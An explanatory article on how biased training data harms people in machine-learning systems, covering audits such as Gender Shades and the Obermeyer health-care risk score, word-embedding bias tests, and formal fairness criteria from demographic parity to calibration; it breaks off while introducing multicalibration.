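# Fairness criteria and better data practices as responses to biased machine learning training data

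## How training data can be biased, and what was done about it

Machine learning builds software from examples, called training data, instead of hand-written rules. Banks use it to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts in the United States to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. When the training data leaves out some people or records them wrongly, the system tends to make more mistakes about them or serve them worse.

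From about 2016, journalists and researchers documented a series of such cases. In response, some computer scientists wrote mathematical definitions of fairness, known as fairness criteria, for systems to satisfy. Others proposed better ways of documenting, collecting and cleaning the data.

### From examples to decisions

Most of the systems at issue rely on supervised learning. Developers gather past cases, each with features and a label. The features are recorded facts, such as an applicant's income or the pixels of a photograph. The label is the recorded answer that the model should learn to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. A learning algorithm then searches for a formula that predicts the labels from the features with the lowest average error across all the examples. A group that supplies 5% of the examples has little weight in that average, so making the formula more accurate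 for that group lowers the average error only slightly.

The formula usually produces a score. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the ideal score as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that the outcome Y is true for a person with features x. Someone then chooses a threshold t, and the system flags everyone whose score exceeds it. If a wrong flag is as bad as a miss, the best threshold is 1/2. If a wrong flag is worse, the threshold should be higher, but the system will then miss more of the people it was meant to catch. People have to judge the relative harm of these errors, since it can't be learned from the training data.

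Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from a single group and flags those it expects to default. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 true positives | 80 false positives | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives | 720 true negatives | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means flagged, whether or not the flag is welcome. The base rate is the share of the group for whom the outcome is true (200 of 1,000, or 20%). The true positive rate is the share of eventual defaulters whom the system flags (160 of 200, or 80%), and the remaining 20% is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the system wrongly flags (80 of 800, or 10%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged applicants who would default (160 of 240, or two thirds). An applicant who would repay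 has most reason to care about the false positive rate, while a loan officer reviewing a flagged application wants to know the positive predictive value.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. The lender's system is right about 880 people in 1,000, but a system that flagged nobody would be right about 800. Accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in a small group. If a system is wrong about half the members of a group that makes up 5% of the population, those mistakes add only 2.5 percentage points to its overall error rate. Audits therefore compute each rate separately by group.

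### Where the data go wrong

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe two imaginary engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, so she collects more photographs of women, and the detector improves. Her co-worker has a model that rarely predicts that women will suit a job. He also collects many more records of women, but his model doesn't improve, because its labels were human assessors' ratings, used as a proxy for actual qualifications, and the ratings in the new records were biased in the same way as the old ones.

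Making a dataset involves sampling people and then measuring something about each of them, and a different step failed in each of the two cases. Collecting more data can fix the sample, but it doesn't change how people are measured.

The smile detector suffered from under-representation, which means the training data had too few examples of a group for the model to learn about it as well as about others. This can happen even in a proportional sample, because a small minority will still supply few examples. Collecting more data fixes the problem if the new data come from the under-represented group, but running the same collection for longer may not help much. For example, Boston's Street Bump app used the sensors in residents' smartphones to detect potholes, and *Introduction*, the textbook's opening chapter, notes that smartphone ownership was higher in the wealthier parts of the city. Another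 year of reports from the same phones would mostly have covered the same streets.

Label bias is harder to repair. It arises when labels are systematically wrong, or measure the wrong thing, for one group more than another. Random labelling mistakes tend to cancel out as the data grow, but systematic ones do not. A common example is the use of arrests to stand for crime. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, imagine two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little effect on whether they offend, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. Yet a model that uses neighbourhood as an input will give that person the higher score, because it predicts arrest and another arrest is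 more likely there. Adding neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. Collecting more records, or more detail about each person, is not a safe remedy for label bias.

Label bias is also hard to detect. If doctors diagnose a disease less often in women, the records alone cannot show whether women have it less often or doctors miss it more often. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, finding out may take a dedicated experimental study.

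Records of past discrimination can mislead even when every entry is correct. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, gave the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission the example of an employer that had consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges. A model trained on that employer's accurate hiring records learns to reject the same graduates, and ten more years of records would reinforce the pattern. Some records reflect a whole society rather than one employer. Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that figure is a question about values that more data can't answer.

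Deleting a protected trait from the data usually fails to prevent bias because other variables act as proxies for it. Evolv, a company that predicted how soon employees would quit, found that distance from home to work was among its best predictors. In a country with segregated housing, distance can also indicate race. Evolv dropped the variable, though Barocas and Selbst reported that other companies used it. Dropping a single proxy may achieve little when a dataset has hundreds of features, because many weak clues, such as a visit to one website, can together identify someone's sex quite accurately. More data makes it easier for a model to combine these clues. Some proxies are also relevant in their own right. Years of programming experience, for example, differ by gender but also bear on whether a person can program.

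The last problem, which researchers call the selective labels problem, is that some outcomes are never observed. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls facing this problem while advising a company on small loans. D'Amour could check the model's decision when it rejected someone the loan officers had approved, because repayment data existed, but not when it approved someone they had refused. The same problem arises in bail decisions, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date.

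Statisticians have standard corrections for unrepresentative samples, most of which give extra weight to the kinds of people the sample has too few of. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that these corrections often fail here, even when the data record everything the decision-makers knew. If the officers refused every applicant of a certain kind, there are no cases of that kind to weight. Adding more loans approved by the same officers would not supply them. The bank would have to lend to some of the people it now turns away, or find the missing information elsewhere.

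Predictive policing can combine several of these faults and amplify them. Officers make arrests in the areas the model selects, and those arrests enter the next round of training data. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this in 2016 with police records from Oakland, California. The algorithm they tested would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates. The feedback concentrated policing further.

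### Two kinds of harm

Biased systems can harm people in two ways. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, described both in a 2017 lecture, which Gizmodo reported in *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a mortgage, a job interview, medical treatment or release before trial. A representational harm occurs when a system reinforces a group's low standing, whether or not anyone loses a resource. One of Crawford's examples was Google Photos labelling Black people as gorillas.

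Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that Google searches for Black-sounding names were more likely to bring up advertisements for arrest records. This association is degrading in itself, and it can also lead an employer who sees the advertisement to reject a job applicant.

Most fairness criteria compare decisions between groups, so they deal with harms of allocation and are hard to apply to harms of representation. A demeaning caption, for example, has no obvious false positive rate. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) lists five types of representational harm, including stereotyping, demeaning and erasing people, and treats all five as measurable only indirectly, through properties that researchers can observe. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, add that the literature often uses "harm" both for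 a system's output and for its effect on the world. They reserve the word for the effect. In their terms, counting stereotyped sentences measures the system's behaviour, and researchers need separate evidence of the harm those sentences do.

### A gap in error rates and a harm to a person

In allocation, too, a gap in error rates describes only a system's outputs, and whether anyone is worse off depends on how those outputs are used. If a bank's software refuses loans automatically, a false positive is in practice a wrongful refusal, but a person who reads the score before deciding may still approve the loan. The kind of error that does harm also varies. A false positive hurts a loan applicant whom the system flags as risky, but when a hospital flags patients for extra care, a false negative hurts a patient who needed that care.

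Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, has since become one of the field's sharper critics. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. One piece of evidence comes from Kentucky, where introducing risk scores in bail decisions benefited white defendants more than Black ones. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. The study that found the disparity did not trace it to greater bias in the scores than in the judges' own discretion, and an audit of the scores alone would have missed the difference between judges.

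Software can also cause harm when its results show no gap between groups. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists who examined one video-interview tool found that adding a bookshelf to the background raised a candidate's score considerably. Such a tool could treat men and women identically and still be a bad way to choose whom to hire.

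Error rates are still useful. Narayanan defends comparing them as a diagnostic, since a gap may be a sign that something in the wider system is discriminatory, but objects to treating equal rates as the goal. That seems right, though a gap is much stronger evidence of harm when the decision follows automatically from the score.

### From exposure to response, 2016 to 2026

Concern about discrimination by computers predates 2016, but several important publications on it appeared that year. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued that the problem would force people to re-examine what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean. In May, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had nearly twice the false positive rate for Black defendants as for white ones. Moritz Hardt and colleagues published a fairness criterion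 requiring equal true positive rates across groups. By 2017, theorists had shown that some of the most appealing criteria cannot generally be satisfied at the same time.

Attention to the data itself grew after 2018, when the Gender Shades audit found that commercial face-analysis systems performed far worse on darker-skinned women. That year, researchers proposed datasheets for datasets and model cards for models, and it became public that Amazon had abandoned a résumé screener with a gender bias. In 2019, a study showed that a widely used health-care risk score used spending to measure medical need, which disadvantaged Black patients.

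Governments responded later. The Dutch cabinet resigned in 2021 over false accusations of welfare fraud, to which an automated system had contributed. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and set data-governance duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit. Those duties have not yet taken effect. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed the main deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the duties. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

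Whether a decade of this work reduced harm is disputed. Narayanan judges that the movement for algorithmic fairness has been "only minimally effective", although he credits it with forcing some companies and police forces to change or scrap particular systems.

No single kind of study can show whether fairness criteria and better data practices work. An audit measures a gap on a certain date, and a second audit can show that the gap has shrunk, but usually not why. Mathematical proofs establish which criteria can hold at once, but not how much the conflict between them harms people in practice. To learn whether a change in the data causes a change in the errors, researchers need controlled experiments that alter the data and hold everything else fixed. Those experiments mostly use ready-made datasets, and if the labels are biased, the measured improvement may not be real. Surveys of practice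 can show whether people fill in documentation forms and whether anyone reads them, and studies of legal compliance can show much the same about statutory duties. Systems in use offer the most direct evidence about harm, but they are the hardest to study because the operator usually controls the data and rarely changes only one thing at a time.

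## Audits that exposed biased data and biased systems

An audit tests a finished system or dataset and compares the results for different groups of people. Most auditors work from outside, without access to the code or training data. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) describes the usual procedure, in which the auditor submits requests as an ordinary user would, records the answers and publishes an analysis. To compare error rates, the auditor must also know the correct answer to each request and which group it concerns. Auditing a dataset is simpler and can consist of counting how many people from each group appear in it.

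Several of the best-known audits date from 2017 to 2019. The auditors could see more in some than in others, and this largely determined whether they could explain the disparities they found.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered bias in commercial face-analysis software while building an art installation that used it to follow people's head movements. *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, from MIT News, reports that the software worked unreliably for darker-skinned users, so a lighter-skinned member of the team had to demonstrate it. Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. In some cases they found no face, and when they did find one, they consistently got her gender wrong. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title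 phrase for discoveries like this one, which people make while using a product.

One person's photographs can't establish a pattern, and the standard benchmarks (datasets for measuring accuracy) were poorly suited to finding one. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) sorted the faces in two benchmarks by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to grade skin from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest), and counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark whose creators had aimed for geographical diversity, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for classifying gender and age. Only 4.4% of IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so even frequent errors on their faces would barely have lowered a product's score.

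Buolamwini and Gebru built a benchmark from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high proportions of women in parliament and their range of skin tones. Lighter-skinned people made up 53.6% of the benchmark, and darker-skinned women 21.3%. A dermatologist decided the final skin types. The photographs were an easy test because most of the politicians faced the camera in steady light.

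In April and May 2017, the pair ran the photographs through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. Each product labelled a face as male or female. The table gives the share of each group that received the wrong label. (The paper describes these figures as one minus the positive predictive value, but its totals add up only if they are shares of each group.)

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
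|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Most of the problem is not visible in the last column. Darker-skinned women accounted for between 61% and 72% of each product's errors, although they were about a fifth of the benchmark. Splitting the results by skin type alone would also not have shown that Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men. For women with the darkest skin, type VI, MIT News gives error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% in two of the products, which is close to guessing.

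The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African photographs separately. They did this because the European parliaments tended to publish sharper pictures than the African ones, and poor photographs could have produced the same pattern. South Africa's photographs were comparable in quality to the European ones, and its parliament had many members of each skin type. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and none of the other South Africans.

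The audit could not show what caused the gap. None of the three companies said what training data it had used, and Buolamwini and Gebru could see only the labels the products returned, plus a confidence score from IBM. The skewed benchmarks help to explain why the vendors might not have noticed the problem, but they do not establish its cause, because a benchmark measures a product's accuracy and need not resemble the pictures the product learned from. Buolamwini and Gebru cautiously suggested that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

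Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tested whether skin tone by itself explains such errors. Almost all of them worked at IBM, but they had only outside access to the company's product. They closely recreated the parliamentarian benchmark and digitally lightened the skin of its 212 darker-skinned women without changing the rest of their faces. IBM's product had misclassified more than 30 of these women. Lightening their skin corrected five of the errors with one technique and nine with another, and the researchers concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. Nine corrections are not negligible, but most of the errors clearly had some other source.

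Muthukumar and colleagues also tested whether hair length explained the gap, because most of the misclassified women had short hair. The gap persisted in classifiers given only faces with the hair cropped out. The researchers then trained a classifier on photographs of celebrities and used a technique that identifies the parts of an image sufficient for a decision. For women, these were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with make-up. If IBM's product worked in a similar way, it would have had trouble with women whose features or make-up differed from those of the mostly light-skinned celebrities in common training sets. That would still be under-representation, but adding darker skin tones alone wouldn't fix it. The researchers called for training data that also varied by profession, culture and income. They did not train a model on such data, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

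### A health-care score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one widely used risk score. The industry applies tools of this type to roughly 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had far better access than Buolamwini and Gebru. They knew the score's inputs, its outputs and the label it was trained to predict, and they had health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

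The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

This happened because the software's label was each patient's cost in the following year, although the programme was for people with complex health needs. The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover was not the reason.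 Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other barriers, including transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients. The software did not use race as an input, but the spending figures already reflected the differences between the groups.

The software used cost as a proxy for need, and an auditor who compared its predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe it as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want audits to establish who chose a system's objective and which alternatives that person or group considered, which would have drawn attention to the choice of cost.

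Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on patients by simulating a different selection. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above that line with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but Obermeyer's team tested new labels separately and got a smaller change. The simulation only moved Black patients in and white patients out, whereas a model with a better label also moves sicker white patients in.

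To test the labels, the researchers trained three models on two-thirds of the hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. They then compared each model's highest-scoring 3% of patients in the remaining third.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
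| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it ranked highest. The model became better at finding sick patients, which was the programme's purpose, but worse at finding expensive ones.

This is a clear case of label bias. The vendor trained its score on national data and the researchers trained their cost model on one hospital's records, yet both favoured white patients. More billing records would not have fixed the bias, because they would only have made the predictions of spending more precise.

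The vendor repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the vendor then changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Because only the label changed, the result is much stronger evidence of a cause than Gender Shades provided.

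This evidence is still about scores, not anyone's health. The paper describes a plan to include the improvement in a later version of the software, but it does not follow patients selected using a corrected score. The new label may also have a milder form of the old label's fault, since hospital records miss illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed.

### Associations learned from web text

Some training data consist of ordinary, unlabeled writing. Developers use such text to make word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of about 300 numbers. A program calculates the numbers from the words that tend to appear nearby, so words used in similar contexts end up with similar lists. Search engines, translation software and other language tools can use the lists as a rough guide to meaning.

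In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) looked for prejudice in GloVe, a public embedding that Stanford researchers made from 840 billion words of web text. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into pairs of categories. Most people sort faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are swapped, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of a mental association.

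An embedding has no reaction time, so Caliskan and colleagues used cosine similarity instead, a number that is higher when two words have more similar lists. Suppose that X is a set of flower names, Y a set of insect names, A a set of pleasant words and B a set of unpleasant words. Each flower or insect name w gets a score:

s(w) = (average similarity of w to the words in A) − (average similarity of w to the words in B)

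A positive score means that the word is closer to the pleasant words. The test then compares the two sets of names:

effect size = (average score in X − average score in Y) ÷ (standard deviation of the scores across X and Y together)

An effect size of zero means that flowers and insects are equally close to pleasant words, and the maximum is 2. To test whether chance could explain the result, the researchers considered other ways of splitting the same flower and insect names into two equal groups and calculated how often the gap would be larger than the real one.

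The same team's 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, gives an effect size of 1.50 for flowers and insects. European American first names were closer to pleasant words than African American first names were, with an effect size of 1.41. Male names were closer to words about careers and female names to words about family (1.81). The researchers also tested names from a well-known hiring experiment, in which economists sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In GloVe, the white-sounding names were again closer to pleasant words (1.50). The match is suggestive, but a name's closeness to pleasant words is only a loose proxy for its effect on the chance of an interview.

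Other associations accurately described the world. Across 50 occupations, how strongly the embedding associated a job title with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of workers in that job in the United States who were women. An embedding without this information would represent the labour market less accurately, but one that keeps it can cause mistakes. Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* reports that Google Translate rendered two gender-neutral Turkish sentences as "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse", although Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she".

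A larger sample of text is unlikely to help here either. GloVe already drew on a vast amount of writing, and the researchers also found significant effects in every test with a different embedding made from Google News. The text was a reasonable record of how people write, including their prejudice. It also under-represented some groups, since several of the African American names were so rare in the web text that the researchers had to leave them out.

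The effect sizes describe associations between words on web pages by an unknown mixture of writers, so they do not measure how prejudiced any group of people is. The test also could not show which pages had produced an association. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presented a method for tracing associations back to the text, while other researchers tried to remove the associations from the embeddings.

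### Finding a cause and counting the people harmed

A careful audit can establish that a disparity exists in the version of a system it tests, even when the company would rather not cooperate. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of the field, quotes an audit definition co-written by Buolamwini that specifies a "fixed algorithm". But commercial products rarely stay fixed for long. IBM, for example, had already introduced a new model when the Gender Shades results came out.

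Identifying the cause of a bias usually takes more access than a system's inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) discusses the objections to audits limited to these, including that the auditor can't study the system's components separately or suggest a remedy. The contrast between Gender Shades and the health-care study supports this. Obermeyer and colleagues could propose a new label because they knew which label the algorithm used. They still could not say how much of the spending gap came from barriers such as transport and how much from the way doctors treated Black patients, which a hospital would need to know to close the gap.

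Counting the people harmed is harder still. The politicians in Gender Shades lost nothing when a product got their gender wrong, and the study did not cover what the companies' customers did with the software. In the health-care case, the rise from 17.7% to 46.5% is in the Black share of patients the software would select automatically, but doctors also had a say in who joined the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random from those with similar scores, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias. To work out how many patients were worse off, researchers would need to know who would have enrolled under a better score and how much the extra care would have improved their health.

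## Formal definitions of fairness

The health-care audit compared how ill Black and white patients were at the same score, while Gender Shades compared error rates. A fairness criterion specifies which of these figures has to be equal between groups. Computer scientists have proposed many criteria, and a system that satisfies one can fail another.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose which patients should have a biopsy for a certain disease. A false positive leads to an unnecessary procedure, and a false negative leaves an illness untreated. The hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two groups. (The numbers are invented.)

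| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged for biopsy | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 350 | 140 |
| False positives | 150 | 60 |
| Flagging rate | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| True positive rate | 350 of 500 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Positive predictive value | 350 of 500 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

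The hospital could defend this model by pointing out that, in both groups, it finds 70% of the sick patients and 70% of its flags are correct. But a healthy patient in group A is four times as likely as one in group B to have an unnecessary biopsy.

In the formulas below, G is a patient's group, Y = 1 means the patient has the disease, and Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the patient. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the model flags a patient in group A.

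### Leaving out the protected attribute

The simplest proposal, called fairness through unawareness, is to withhold the protected attribute from the model, so that Ŷ depends only on the other features, X. This is appealing because everyone faces the same rule, but its main weakness is that other features act as proxies, as commuting distance did for race in Evolv's data.

Leaving out the protected attribute can even create bias. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) imagine a car insurer that can't observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer them, but are no more likely to drive aggressively or have accidents. If the insurer sets its prices by colour alone, it overcharges that group.

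Knowing each driver's race would solve the problem. Let G be race and U be aggressiveness, and suppose that the preference for red is X = aG + bU and the accident rate is Y = cU. Then Y = (c/b)(X − aG), so the insurer needs G to subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race and leave only the part that comes from aggressiveness.

Checking for bias also requires the protected attribute, because the hospital could not fill in the two columns of the table without a record of each patient's group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) states that group criteria and counterfactual fairness cannot be applied directly when demographic data are incomplete. Some of these data may become scarcer in the United States, where the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law voted in December 2026 to drop a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of companies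 to report workforce demographics, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026).

Even complete records may not be enough to measure fairness in small groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that standard audits of small subgroups often report violations that are only noise. If a subgroup has 20 sick patients, each additional one the model identifies raises the true positive rate by five percentage points. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for group size.

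### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires the model to flag each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The moral idea is that group membership should not change a person's chance of receiving a benefit or burden. The hospital's model fails this standard because its rates for the two groups are 50% and 20%.

A perfect model, one that flagged exactly the patients who had the disease, would still flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B. To equalize the rates, the hospital could flag 350 patients in each group. But at least 150 sick patients in group A would then go without a biopsy, and at least 150 healthy patients in group B would have one.

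The criterion also permits careless or hostile selection within each group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes firms that make sure they interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones. When those candidates do badly, the firms have an excuse for rejecting others like them. Poor selection can also happen without malice if a model has so little training data about a group that it picks members almost at random.

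US employment law has used a looser version of this comparison since 1978. Under the four-fifths rule in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". If the biopsies were job offers, group B's rate, at 40% of group A's, would be well below that threshold. Smaller gaps can also count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if the numbers are small. An employer can defend a test by showing that it is a valid way to select people for the job, a defence that demographic parity does not allow.

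The guidelines may not last. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that they are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable for unequal outcomes. The EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

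### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria that take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds requires this and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

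The hospital's model satisfies equal opportunity because it finds 70% of the sick patients in each group. It fails equalized odds because its false positive rate is 30% in one group and 7.5% in the other.

Equalized odds and equal opportunity rest on the moral idea that people with the same outcome should have the same chance of a given decision, whatever their group. In lending, for example, people who would repay should be equally likely to get a loan. A perfect model always satisfies both criteria, but it may violate demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues argue that their approach moves the burden of uncertainty from the group to the decision-maker. A lender that predicts poorly for a small group might otherwise refuse that group's members. Under these criteria, poor predictions cost the lender money, so it has a reason to collect better data.

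To estimate that cost, they simulated a lender using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The lender made money on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. It could set a separate threshold for each racial group, and the researchers calculated how much of its maximum profit it would keep under different rules.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
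| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely than white people to qualify under a single threshold. Demographic parity reversed this gap.

Equalized odds was expensive for the lender because the scores were less accurate for minorities. To equalize both error rates, the lender had to make its decisions about every group as inaccurate as its decisions about the group it predicted worst. This made it slightly harder for reliable borrowers in every group to get a loan. Closing a gap by worsening results for the better-served group is called levelling down, and it is one of the best-known objections to equalized odds.

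Unequal error rates can also arise without any unfairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were as good as anyone could expect. Yet the dry days had been given an 80% chance of rain in the first city and only 20% in the second. The mayor of the rainier city could complain that the forecaster was unfairly pessimistic about its sunny days, but nobody could have known in advance which days those would be. Similarly, some of the gap between the hospital's false positive rates may exist only because the disease is more common in group A.

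Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on any criterion based only on group, outcome and prediction. They compared two hypothetical situations. In one, the best predictor of repayment uses race, or a stand-in for it such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs by race but directly determines whether people repay. Many people would object to the first predictor and accept the second. They chose the numbers so that group, outcome and prediction had exactly the same statistical pattern in both situations, so no test using only those three facts can tell them apart. They therefore recommend using their criteria to find possible problems, not to prove that a system is fair or unfair.

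### Predictive parity, calibration and multicalibration

Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The moral idea is that a flag should be equally strong evidence about anyone flagged. When the hospital's model flags a patient, a doctor can expect the flag to be right 70% of the time, whichever group the patient belongs to.

Predictive parity ignores the people the model does not flag. The hospital could flag only ten patients in group B, seven of them sick, and still have a positive predictive value of 70%, but its true positive rate for the group would fall from 70% to 3.5%.

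Calibration applies the same idea to scores. If R is the score, then for every score r:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B)

A stricter version also requires both sides to equal r, so 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 must have the disease. Suppose the hospital's model gives a score of 0.7 to every patient it flags, 0.3 to everyone else in group A and 0.075 to everyone else in group B. These scores are calibrated, because 150 of the 500 unflagged patients in group A have the disease (30%), as do 60 of the 800 in group B (7.5%).

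Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity. If every flagged patient in group A had a score of 0.9 and every flagged patient in group B had a score of 0.6, perfectly calibrated scores would give positive predictive values of 90% and 60%. Calibration also generally conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ between groups.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated but useless for telling members of the same group apart, because it could give them all the group's average. For example, the hospital could score everyone in group A at 0.5 and everyone in group B at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, it would then biopsy everyone in group A and no one in group B, missing the 200 people in group B who were sick.

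They proposed multicalibration to prevent this. It requires the scores to be approximately calibrated in every subgroup S in a large collection, whose members may overlap:

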